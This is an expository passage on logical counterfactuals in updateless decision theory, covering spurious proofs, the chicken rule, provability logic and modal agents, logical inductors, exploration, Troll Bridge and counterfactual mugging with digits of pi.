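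*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a case where U() runs a long computation before returning the payoff for the $10 bill. If the genuine proof takes a million characters and a spurious proof takes 1,000, an agent with M = 10,000 and K = 30,000 can find only the spurious one. The contradiction that would trigger the chicken rule also requires the genuine proof, which is too long for the agent to find, so the agent may take the $5.

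Raising the limits might not help. A commenter on Nesov's post noted that the limits are part of the agent's code, so changing them could also change the lengths of proofs about the agent. Nesov agreed that this was possible, though it doesn't happen in his example, because the honest proofs in Newcomb's problem don't use the code of A(). If a proof only has to quote the agent's code, the effect is small, because the number of digits in K grows as log K, so some M will be large enough. But if T can prove a payoff only by tracing the agent's run, no M is large enough, because the trace has to cover every string the agent checks.

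The consistency example in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* has a version with limited proof search that shows this difficulty. Action 1 pays 10 only if T is consistent, and the agent takes action 1 only if it finds a proof of at most n characters that action 1 pays 10. As before, such a proof would let T prove its own consistency, so the agent takes action 2.

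T can still prove "if A() = 1 then U() = 10" by running the agent and refuting A() = 1, but the proof must be longer than n characters. The unwanted conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", has a proof whose length grows only as log n, so the gap between the two proof lengths widens as n increases.

### Agents that know their own search order

Without the chicken rule, an agent's choice can depend on its search order, as it did in the five-and-ten problem. Benson-Tilsen worked out exactly how for his oracle agents. If T refutes an action, the agent records the first payoff it tries for that action. Otherwise it records the actual payoff.

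Suppose the agent chooses between three bills:

| Bill | Actual payoff | First payoff tried |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5 | 8 |
| $10 | 10 | 7 |
| $20 | 20 | 0 |

If T proves that the agent doesn't take the $20, the agent records 0 for the $20 and either 10 or 7 for the $10 bill, so it doesn't take the $20. T can prove this implication from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the agent doesn't take the $20.

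The agent doesn't take the $5 either. If it did, a sound T couldn't refute that action, so the agent would record the actual payoff of 5. But it records at least 7 for the $10 bill. The agent therefore takes the $10. If the first value it tried for the $10 bill had been 3 instead of 7, it would have taken the $5.

Ignoring ties, Benson-Tilsen's general theorem lets us predict the agent's choice without searching for any proofs. We need only two numbers for each action, its actual payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for it. Action A dominates action B if both of A's numbers are higher than the first payoff tried for B. The agent takes the one action that dominates every action with a higher actual payoff and isn't dominated by any action with a lower actual payoff.

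The theorem assumes that T is sound, that T proves the actual payoff of each action, and that payoffs depend only on what the agent does. It covers an agent that orders payoffs and queries an oracle about them, so it doesn't establish which proof a search ordered by proof length would find first.

The theorem covers universes where the agent could easily avoid the problem. As Benson-Tilsen admits, instead of using conditionals about itself, the agent could prove what various other programs would earn in its place, because any program that takes the same action gets the same payoff. He keeps the self-referential conditionals because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction.

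### Provability logic

Arguments like these reuse a few facts about what Peano arithmetic (T) can prove about its own proofs. Provability logic collects those facts into a small system that adds an operator □ to ordinary logic, where □P means that T proves P.

The standard system, GL, is named after Gödel and Löb. Besides the rules of ordinary logic, it has two axioms, and a rule that lets us infer □P once we have proved P:

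- □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q)
- □(□P → P) → □P

The first axiom is that T's theorems are closed under modus ponens, and the second is Löb's theorem, both stated inside T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the philosopher Timothy Smiley first wrote Löb's theorem as a modal principle in 1963, in a paper about the logical basis of ethics that didn't discuss arithmetic. Logicians developed provability logic rapidly in the early 1970s.

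We can use GL to work out how programs that refer to themselves behave. The program L(), for example, returns 1 if T proves that L() returns 1. If p is the statement "L() = 1", the code gives us the equation p ↔ □p. A theorem by Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi, which van Benthem states in general form, guarantees that we can solve any such equation as long as p occurs only inside □ on the right. A mechanical procedure finds the solution, and any two solutions are logically equivalent.

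When the equation contains no other unknowns, we can solve it by working through levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each level, □P counts as true if P is true at all lower levels. Level 0 has no levels below it, so every □P is true there, as it would be if T were inconsistent. T proves a statement of this kind exactly when it is true at every level. The statement is actually true if it is true from some level onwards.

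For L(), p is true at level 0 because □p is true there. Therefore p is also true at level 1, then at level 2, and at every later level. So T proves that L() = 1, as we found before from Löb's theorem.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses this logic to build "modal agents", which read each other's source code before they play. Two such agents can cooperate even if their code differs, and some never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *A primer on provability logic* reports that two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a program that computes what any two modal agents do against each other. It was fast enough to check the paper's examples.

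### UDT without the chicken rule

Slepnev later wrote UDT in the same form. His modal agent has no separate chicken rule:

```
A():
    for each possible payoff u, from highest to lowest:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if T proves "if A() = a then U() = u", return a
    return a default action
```

The agent refers to U() and to its own action only inside statements of the form "T proves ...", so the fixed-point theorem applies. U() can still run the agent directly, as in Newcomb's problem.

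Suppose this agent faces the five-and-ten problem, with 10 and 5 as the only possible payoffs, and considers the $5 bill first for each payoff. It first checks whether T proves that taking the $5 pays 10. Since T proves that taking the $5 pays 5, this is the same as checking whether T proves that the agent doesn't take the $5. If T doesn't prove this, the agent checks whether T proves that taking the $10 pays 10. T does, so it takes the $10. So if s is the statement "A() = 5", the code implies s ↔ □(not s).

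If the agent considers the $10 first, it starts by checking whether T proves that taking the $10 pays 10. This check succeeds at every level.

| Level | Agent that considers the $5 first | Agent that considers the $10 first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the $5 | takes the $10 |
| 1 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 |
| 2 and above | takes the $10 | takes the $10 |

Both agents take the $10, but T can prove different things about them. It can't prove that the first agent takes the $10, because that statement is false at level 0. Level 0 corresponds to the models in the previous section where T counts as inconsistent and the chicken rule makes the agent act.

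T does prove that the second agent takes the $10. It therefore proves that the agent does not take the $5, and so also proves the spurious conditional that taking the $5 would pay 10. This is harmless because the agent already gets the highest possible payoff.

The same holds in general. If T refutes any action, it proves that this action gives the highest possible payoff. The agent then returns an action during its first pass, while it is still looking for that payoff. This may be the refuted action or an earlier one, but either way T has proved that it gives the highest payoff. So if T is sound, either the agent gets the highest possible payoff or T refutes none of its actions. Slepnev dropped the chicken rule because searching from the highest payoff down already protects the agent from any spurious conditional that could lower its payoff.

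The same qualification applies to Soares and Fallenstein's best-first algorithm. In their blackmail example, if the algorithm considers refusing before it considers paying, T proves that the agent refuses and therefore that it does not pay. That is harmless too, since refusing gives the best outcome.

We can restore the full effect of the chicken rule by adding a payoff that the agent can't get. Suppose $100 is on the list but neither bill is worth $100. The agent starts by checking whether T proves that some action pays $100. T could prove this only by proving that the agent doesn't take that action, and the agent would then take it. So if T is sound, it doesn't prove for either bill that the agent won't take it.

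### Whether every optimal agent plays chicken

According to a later argument, which superseded Benson-Tilsen's theorem, UDT with the chicken rule is the only procedure that always does best in simple universes. A simple universe looks up the agent's action in a table and returns the corresponding payoff. The argument covers every agent that learns about the universe only by asking an oracle which conditionals of the form "if A() = a then U() = u" are provable in T.

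Suppose such an agent has two actions and takes action 2 whenever T refutes action 1.

```
1. T proves A() ≠ 1.                     supposition
2. A() = 2                               from line 1 and the code of A()
3. A() ≠ 1                               from line 2
4. If T proves A() ≠ 1, then A() ≠ 1.    from lines 1 to 3
```

By Löb's theorem, T proves A() ≠ 1, so the agent takes action 2. The proof doesn't use the payoff of action 1, so the agent will still take action 2 if we change the table to make action 1 pay a million dollars more than action 2. To do best in every simple universe, the agent must at least sometimes respond to a proof in T that A() ≠ 1 by taking action 1.

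An agent could respond differently depending on which other actions T refutes, so the full proof covers the possible combinations of refutations. It shows that an optimal agent must apply the chicken rule to its actions one at a time, at least in the cases that can arise, and then take the action with the highest payoff. The agent may use the payoffs it has already learned to decide which action to check next.

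The argument assumes that the agent returns something for any set of oracle answers that a theory could give, that T proves a payoff for every action, and that there are infinitely many possible payoffs. The last premise ensures that we can always write a higher payoff into the table. Modal UDT doesn't need a separate rule because its list of payoffs has a highest entry to start from.

The argument depends heavily on the restriction on what the agent can query. A program that read the payoffs directly from the table would also do best in every simple universe, without checking what T proves about its own action. The argument therefore shows that an agent needs the rule if it chooses by conditionals about itself, but not that it must choose that way.

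It also doesn't extend easily to universes with several agents. If another agent consults its own oracle, T can't rule out that this oracle answers yes to everything, since T can't prove its own consistency. T may then prove no payoff for some actions.

### Problems built to defeat the agent

A more complicated universe can be fair and still defeat modal UDT. Let B() be a modal agent with two actions, and let U() pay whoever does something different:

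```
U():
    if A() = B(), return 5
    otherwise, return 10
```

When B() is the agent in this problem, the two calls match, so T proves that the payoff is 5 whatever B() does. B() first checks whether T proves that action 1 pays 10, then checks the same for action 2. T could prove either claim only by proving that B() doesn't take that action, but B() would take the action if T proved the claim, so a sound T proves neither. B() next finds that T proves a payoff of 5 for action 1, so it returns 1 and gets $5, while a program that always returns 2 gets $10.

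The problem is fair in the sense that payoffs depend only on actions. Every program that returns 1 gets $5, and every program that returns 2 gets $10. The same trick works against any decision procedure we can write in provability logic, so none of them does best on every fair problem. This is compatible with the uniqueness argument, because this U() runs a copy of the agent it is meant to defeat and so isn't a simple lookup table.

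One reply is that U() merely contains a calculation slightly too hard for B(), and that the other program does better because its author knew the answer. The values of B() support this, since it returns 1 at level 0, 2 at level 1, and 1 from level 2 onwards. T can't prove that B() = 1, because that is false at level 1. But adding the true axiom that T does not prove its own inconsistency excludes levels 0 and 1, so the stronger theory proves that B() = 1. A modal agent that uses the stronger theory can therefore prove that action 2 yields 10, and takes action 2.

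A similar repair works for any problem that T can prove to be fair. If we add true axioms that specify each action's payoff, modal UDT will get the best payoff available. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a version of this result that doesn't require the agent to know every payoff. On such a problem, modal UDT does at least as well as any rival procedure written in provability logic, provided modal UDT's theory can prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets.

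Each repair works only for the problem it was made for. If we replace B() in the code of U() with a modal agent that uses the stronger theory, that agent also gets $5.

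## Probabilities in place of proofs

An agent that reasons only by proof has to ignore any payoff T doesn't settle. Dai's original proposal used probabilities instead, and the simplest way to get them is the evidential one, which is to calculate the expected payoff given that the agent takes each action:

E(U | A() = a) = Σ u · P(U() = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a)

The sum runs over the possible payoffs u. In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take either bill and is certain that each pays its face value. Then the $10 bill is worth 10 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 10, the $5 bill is worth 5 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 5, and the agent takes the $10.

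Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. The formula for the $10 bill becomes 10 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. If we multiply both sides by P(A() = 10) to remove the division, we get E × 0 = 0, which is true for any number E. Much as with vacuous truth, the agent's beliefs are then consistent with any payoff for taking the $10, although no contradiction arises.

Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that obeys this theory and knows its own source code must therefore already know what it will do.

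### When the probability is small but not zero

No real agent is completely certain what it will do, since its hardware could fail. The formula therefore gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the unlikely action would come about.

Suppose an agent takes the $10 only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits, which happens with probability 0.001. In nine out of ten of those cases, the agent then breaks down and ends up with nothing.

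| | Gets $0 | Gets $5 | Gets $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 | 0 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Takes the $10 | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The agent expects $10 × 0.0001 / 0.001 = $1 given that it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. Its beliefs may be accurate, because damaged agents do badly. But an undamaged agent that took the $10 would get $10. This calculation leads undamaged agents to take the $5, so only damaged agents take the $10.

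Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent would even pay a significant sum to have itself reset, given that it takes the best action. They think the main problem is that the formula, even when it is defined, can pick up correlations between an action and whatever would cause the agent to take it. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake within that 95%.

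### Probabilities for undecided mathematics

A realistic agent doesn't know every logical truth, so it can be uncertain about its own output until it has computed that output. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time.

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the statement a probability of 50% that day. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process proves theorems. For example, by day n it might have found every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of up to n characters.

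A trader is a strategy that places orders based on the prices so far. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a market that cannot be exploited by any trader whose orders can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n).

This condition forces prices to reflect patterns before individual cases are proved. Suppose a program outputs only even numbers, but each output takes years to compute. If the market kept pricing "the next output is even" at 50 cents, a trader could buy that share every time and grow rich. The price must therefore approach $1 long before the deductive process confirms each case. If nobody can efficiently predict distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

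Self-reference could cause trouble here too. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Traders would then profit by buying it below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. They prove that a computable logical inductor exists, but their algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees apply only in the long run.

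### Bets that nobody settles

An agent can use a logical inductor to estimate each action's payoff and take the action with the highest estimate. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes a problem with this approach that comes from conditional bets, which are void if their condition is false.

Traders can build such bets from ordinary shares. Suppose "A() = 10" costs 20 cents and "A() = 10 and U() = 10" costs 10 cents, so the probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the $10 is 0.5. A trader buys one share of the second statement for 10 cents and sells half a share of the first for 10 cents, so the bet costs nothing overall. If the agent takes the $10, the trader gains 50 cents if the agent gets paid and loses 50 cents otherwise. If the agent takes the $5, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

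Suppose the agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the $5 bill pays 5 if the agent takes it, and that the $10 bill pays 0 if the agent takes it. The other traders are too poor to change the prices much. The agent therefore takes the $5, so the bets about the $5 are accurate and the bets about the $10 are void. The trader keeps its money and makes the same bets the next day. A trader that bets correctly on the $10 can't profit, because its bets are void too. The market therefore satisfies the definition of a logical inductor while the agent takes the $5 forever.

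The example starts with an unusually rich trader, so this doesn't happen with every logical inductor. A reader asked whether the example was representative, and whether adding traders who keep each action's probability above some minimum would fix the problem. The reply was that such worst-case analysis probably points to real problems, though it is hard to be sure. The proposed fix fails because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, and keeping the probability of that action above a minimum doesn't ensure that the agent ever takes it.

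Another reply was that proofs can prevent the agent's false belief in this particular case. T has a short proof that if A() = 10 then U() = 10, so if prices must be consistent with everything proved so far, the rich trader can't push the conditional payoff of the $10 down to 0. But Garrabrant's example represents decisions where the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalize from experience, and in those decisions the false belief can persist.

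*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) deals with untested beliefs by making the agent act on them. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent has to follow its recommendations on a set of test occasions, and may keep ignoring it only if the rewards fall short of what it promised. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 would pass every test, so the agent couldn't keep taking the $5. The agent doesn't need to know why an option pays what it does. For instance, it can learn that an option is worth 1/2 on average without predicting any single payoff.

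### Exploring at random

A more common remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent chooses at random with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it thinks best. In Garrabrant's example, the agent would then sometimes take the $10, and the rich trader would lose money each time. The agent learns to take the $10 on all but a small fraction of days.

An agent that reasons with probabilities can use exploration in the way a proof-based agent uses the chicken rule. The chicken rule can also be extended to probabilities, so that the agent takes any action to which it assigns a probability of zero, or one below ε. Demski and Garrabrant suggest such a rule as a good way to explore, because the agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing from it about its ordinary choices.

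An obvious problem is that some actions are disastrous even if taken only once. If a button would destroy the world, an agent that can press the button and explores forever will eventually do so. Garrabrant thinks a bigger problem is that an agent can now take the same action for two different reasons, and the consequences may depend on the reason.

Suppose the agent also gets a bonus of $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to the agent taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Say the agent explores on 2% of days, picking a bill by coin toss.

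| Usual choice | Bonus | Total if it takes the $5 | Total if it takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $99 | $104 | $109 |
| $10 | $1 | $6 | $11 |

The bonus stays the same when the agent explores, so whatever it usually does, it finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 and usually gets $11, when it could usually have had $104. Garrabrant argues that for the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. Its random defections don't affect the opponent's prediction, so they look profitable. As it defects more often, the opponent comes to expect this and defects too, but the agent treats that as unrelated to its own choice.

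Demski and Garrabrant give a more familiar example, in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Exploration makes stealing look attractive because a single random theft might go unpredicted and unpunished, but a habit of stealing would cost the applicant the job.

We could make exploration depend on the inductor's beliefs from an earlier day, so that a powerful predictor can work out when it will happen. The bonus would then respond to exploration in the right way. But the agent can also tell from its later beliefs whether it is about to explore, so by the time it decides, it again assigns a probability close to zero to the action it won't take.

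### Troll Bridge

Even if every action has a positive probability, the agent can draw the wrong conclusion from supposing that it takes a particular action. Sam Eisenstat found an example called Troll Bridge, which Abram Demski popularized. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10.

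In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. This resembles the earlier problem where an action yielded 10 only if T was consistent. An agent that acts only on proofs can't establish that the bridge is safe, so staying put is reasonable. But it also proves that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed, which seems wrong.

An agent that uses probabilities shouldn't need a proof of safety. If it thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Let P be a probability distribution that gives 1 to everything T proves and 0 only to what T refutes. The agent includes a chicken rule for probabilities, and the troll punishes it for crossing because of that rule:

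```
A():
    if P(A() = cross) = 0, return cross
    if P(A() = stay) = 0, return stay
    return the action with the higher expected payoff, or stay if they tie

U():
    if A() = stay, return 0
    if P(A() = cross) = 0, return −10
    otherwise, return 10
```

Let B be the statement "if A() = cross then U() = −10".

```
1. T proves B.                                  supposition
2. A() = cross                                  supposition
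3. P(A() = cross) = 0, or crossing has an       from line 2 and the code of A()
   expected payoff above 0.
4. If P(A() = cross) is above 0, crossing has   from line 1, since P respects
   an expected payoff of −10.                   what T proves
5. P(A() = cross) = 0                           from lines 3 and 4
6. U() = −10                                    from lines 2 and 5
7. If A() = cross then U() = −10, which is B.   from lines 2 to 6
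8. If T proves B, then B.                       from lines 1 to 7
```

T can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves B. The agent is then certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays. If T is sound, it doesn't refute "A() = cross", so P(A() = cross) is above zero and the troll has no reason to blow up the bridge. It seems the agent could cross and collect 10.

The size of the penalty makes no difference. If the explosion had a utility of −0.000001 instead of −10, the same proof would go through and the agent would still stay. The agent is certain that the explosion would happen if it didn't stay, so it isn't weighing a small chance of disaster against a likely gain.

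This argument involves no deductive explosion, because T together with "A() = cross" is consistent. The agent also never divides by zero. Nor is B spurious. As in Fallenstein's example, it holds in every model of T where the agent crosses, because in those models the agent crosses only under the chicken rule. The chicken rule keeps the supposition of crossing consistent, but the agent still learns the wrong thing from it. Counterfactuals therefore can't consist only of provable conditionals, unless we accept that the agent is right to stay.

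Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Similarly, crossing the bridge is evidence that something is wrong with the agent's reasoning. Demski also imagines a chess player who sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only bad players endanger their queens and that a bad player would bungle the following moves. The player should work out the move's consequences before deciding that it is a bad player's move.

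Readers have disagreed about how bad the agent's reasoning is. One proposed that B is the right conditional for an observer, who should expect an explosion after seeing the agent start to cross, but the wrong one for the agent to use while deciding. Demski agreed, and took this to be the problem. Another reader objected that the proof depends on details of the code, such as what the agent does in a tie. But if the agent crosses in a tie, the troll can be set up to punish that as well, and the proof works again.

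### Whether a limited agent can cross

The proof assumes that the agent gives probability 1 to every theorem of T. A real agent might not have found the proof of B, so line 4 could fail. Demski answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length supports him. Under the weaker assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, an agent that checks all proofs up to a large enough length and always acts on what it finds probably can't escape the problem merely because checking is inefficient.

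Logical inductors are harder to analyze because they don't always adopt a theorem as soon as someone proves it. In their version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in order to explore. Demski claimed that such an agent might cross safely for a long time, then discover the Löbian proof and stop. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) calls his argument sketchy and suggests that the agent may be able to keep crossing. The paper assigns a payoff of 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to an explosion, and 0.5 to staying.

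One way to get the agent to cross is to limit how much each trader can bet. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader that has a proof of B can keep betting on B until the agent believes it. With a limit on bets, a proof of B might not change the price enough to stop the agent from crossing. T then can't show that the agent would stay if it proved B, and the Löbian argument fails. This solution worries Demski because the agent would make worse decisions if its beliefs followed proofs more closely.

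An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning faces a milder problem. If it initially believes that crossing is bad, it crosses only to explore, the troll punishes it, and it keeps believing that crossing is bad. If it initially believes that crossing is good, it crosses every time. Its behavior depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the agent in the Löbian proof refuses to cross whatever its other beliefs are.

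### Demski's later view

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed a solution that draws on two views he thinks are each wrong on their own.

Under the inferential theory, we should suppose an action in the same way as we take in new information. Evidential decision theory and proof-based UDT both work like this. If such an agent knows that crossing leads to an explosion and supposes that it crosses, it must conclude that there will be an explosion, so it fails at Troll Bridge.

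The alternative, which Eisenstat favored for some time, is to treat counterfactuals as subjective. On this view, a theory of counterfactuals should work like probability theory, which constrains how our beliefs fit together but leaves most of them open. Its main rule is that if B would be true given A, and A is true, then B is true. An agent could therefore keep believing that crossing would be safe, even after proving B, as long as it didn't cross and find out otherwise.

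Demski thinks this allows too much. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a Dutch book, a set of bets that it will accept but that together are sure to lose it money. He concludes that the two should agree in any situation the agent actually faces. But the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other, so they can differ in situations it only supposes.

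In the bridge problem, suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. In the Löbian argument, we assume that T proves B, which lowers the conditional expectation of crossing to −10. But the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, so the agent may still cross for a good reason. We therefore cannot infer that the chicken rule made it cross, and the argument fails. Without that proof of B, the conditional expectation can also be 10, matching the counterfactual one.

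The troll could respond by blowing up the bridge whenever an agent crosses because the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll punishes everyone who doesn't choose by conditional expectations, while those who do don't cross. Nobody can then get across, so we have no reason to think the agent is making a mistake.

He hasn't found a theory that makes the two kinds of expectation agree when they should, and untested beliefs make it hard to find one. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the large one. One trader thinks, correctly, that taking one box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. Another thinks the contents don't depend on the choice. The agent takes one box and gets $10. The second trader infers that taking both would have paid $11, and if most of the market agrees, that becomes the price. The first trader probably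 loses the money it bet on $1, even though it was right. An ordinary conditional bet would at least have returned its money.

Demski would therefore like the agent to use conditional bets, but proofs change the value of ordinary ones. If T proves B, a share in "the agent crosses and gets 10" becomes worthless, and the conditional probability of getting 10 falls to zero. He suggests a new kind of bet that is void when its condition is false and doesn't automatically lose its value after such a proof. This would mean abandoning the formula at the start of this section even where it doesn't divide by zero, which is a lot to give up for a construction that nobody has yet shown to work. Philosophers have questioned the formula as a definition of conditional probability, mostly because of cases with probability zero, but Demski believes they still accept it in other cases.

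One reader brought up infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which an agent guards against the worst case over a set of hypotheses, and asked for a situation where such agents would do badly because they don't respect logic. Demski had no example. He thinks these agents might handle Troll Bridge well by discarding hypotheses that fail, but that this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is. Another reader worried that a system without formal proofs could still come to reason in a way that resembles logic, and that a troll could then punish it for something that resembles inconsistency. Demski took this concern seriously.

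*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies the related question of when agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of UDT, keep their properties over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that agents that use probabilities avoid that obstacle, and the paper sketches positive results for them. However, an agent with good reason to keep its decision procedure might still need an account of what would happen if it crossed the bridge.

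## Logical facts the agent discovers rather than decides

An agent deciding whether to cross a bridge supposes something about its own output. An updateless agent also has to decide how to respond to information, some of which may be mathematical. To compare its possible responses, it may have to suppose that a digit of pi is different, even though nothing it does can affect that digit.

### Upstream and downstream facts

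A logical fact is downstream of an agent if it depends on the agent's output, and upstream if the agent's output depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, the value of U() is downstream of A(). If A() calculates a digit of pi and acts on the result, the digit is upstream of A(). Vladimir Nesov, in *Ambient Decision Theory*, emphasizes that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. For instance, the code of U() never changes, but the agent's choice helps determine which number it returns. "The 10,000th digit of pi" is also a fixed definition, but the agent has no control over the digit.

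We can't explain "depends" by saying that the fact would be different if the agent's output were different, because that is itself a logical counterfactual, which is what we are trying to explain. Checking which programs call which isn't enough either, because a program can call A() and ignore the result, and a predictor can depend on the agent without calling it.

For an agent with the chicken rule and a provability oracle, we can try defining dependence by what T proves. A fact depends on A() if T proves that the fact holds when A() returns 1 and fails when A() returns 2. A sound T refutes neither action, so these conditionals can't be provable merely because their if-clauses are false. In Newcomb's problem, "U() = 1,000,000" meets this definition, but "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" doesn't, because T proves it outright.

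This definition has two weaknesses. If T can prove that A() returns 1, then T proves every conditional that begins "if A() returns 2", so the digit of pi counts as depending on the agent. The definition also doesn't distinguish facts that depend on the agent's action from facts that the action depends on. In Fallenstein's problem, action 1 pays nothing if T proves that the agent doesn't take it. T proves that if the agent takes action 1, such a proof exists. If the agent applies the chicken rule to action 1 first, T also proves that if the agent takes action 2, no such proof exists. The existence of the proof therefore counts as depending on the agent, although the agent checks for the proof before it acts.

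*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the general question by ignoring logical counterfactuals and counting two algorithms as equivalent only if someone can construct the equivalence. That criterion may be enough to relate an agent to its predictor, but it doesn't help with suppositions about pi.

### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega calculates the 10,000th decimal digit. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. As before, suppose the agent starts with $100.

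| Policy | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Average before calculating the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The average assumes that the agent considers even and odd equally likely. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is 8, it expects $0 from paying and $100 from refusing. An agent that updates its beliefs would still pay if it gave "odd" a probability above 1/101, or about 1%, but the completed calculation leaves less doubt than that.

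The agent can also prove that the digit is even, so explosion returns. If the agent supposes that the digit is odd, it can derive both that Omega pays $10,000 and that Omega pays nothing. The chicken rule can't prevent this, because no instruction in the agent's code could make a proven statement about pi false.

The commenter who made the 2025 argument accepted that explosion occurs here but thought the mugging could still work with a logical coin. They thought it probably couldn't be formalized and might always be partly subjective.

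### What Omega has to calculate

Omega has the same difficulty as the agent. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit were even.

In the simplest version, Omega tells a copy of the agent that the digit is even and observes the response. Dai agreed that the copy's response is an objective fact, which we can find by running the agent's code on that message. But if the copy checks the digit, it discovers that Omega is lying. Its response to an obvious lie may differ from what it would do if the digit were even.

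Nesov proposed changing the agent's code instead. The 10,001st digit of pi is 5, so the following program refuses to pay:

```
A():
    if the 10,001st digit of pi is even, pay
    otherwise, refuse
```

To find out what this program would do if the digit were even, Omega replaces its test of the digit with the answer "yes" and runs the altered program, which pays. This creates no contradiction because the altered program is an ordinary program that never calculates the digit.

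But Omega has to know which part of the code to replace, and a real agent's code might not have a separate part for this test. Nesov thought the meaning of the question would identify the right part. Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi, and how Omega would work out what happens if 0 is odd. Nesov answered that such a basic fact affects much more of an agent's thinking, so the change would be harder to make, but that he still trusted the general idea.

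Another question in the discussion was what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in decimal would add 30 and 8 to get 38. A computer that multiplies in binary may never calculate 3 × 3 as a separate step, so it isn't clear what to change. So the answer seems to depend on the method of calculation as well as the mathematics.

Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were. The answer Omega gets depends on Omega's own code. An agent that knew that code and expected a large enough reward would rewrite itself so that Omega's method gave the profitable answer. Dai argued that if we include such problems, no decision algorithm is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent running any algorithm would sometimes want to replace it.

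He also suggested a way for the agent to pay without supposing anything impossible. If Omega runs altered copies of the agent, an agent whose check returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or it is an altered copy. It should therefore act as if it didn't know the digit. The agent then faces ordinary uncertainty about which program it is, but Omega still has to decide which part of the agent to alter.

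Commenters on Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed using proof length. If T together with "the digit is even" has a short proof that the agent pays, while T's shortest proof that the digit is odd is very long, Omega concludes that the agent would have paid. This method gives at most one answer. If the agent's paying and its refusing both had proofs of up to M characters, we could combine them to refute "the digit is even" in about 2M characters, but we assumed that every refutation is much longer.

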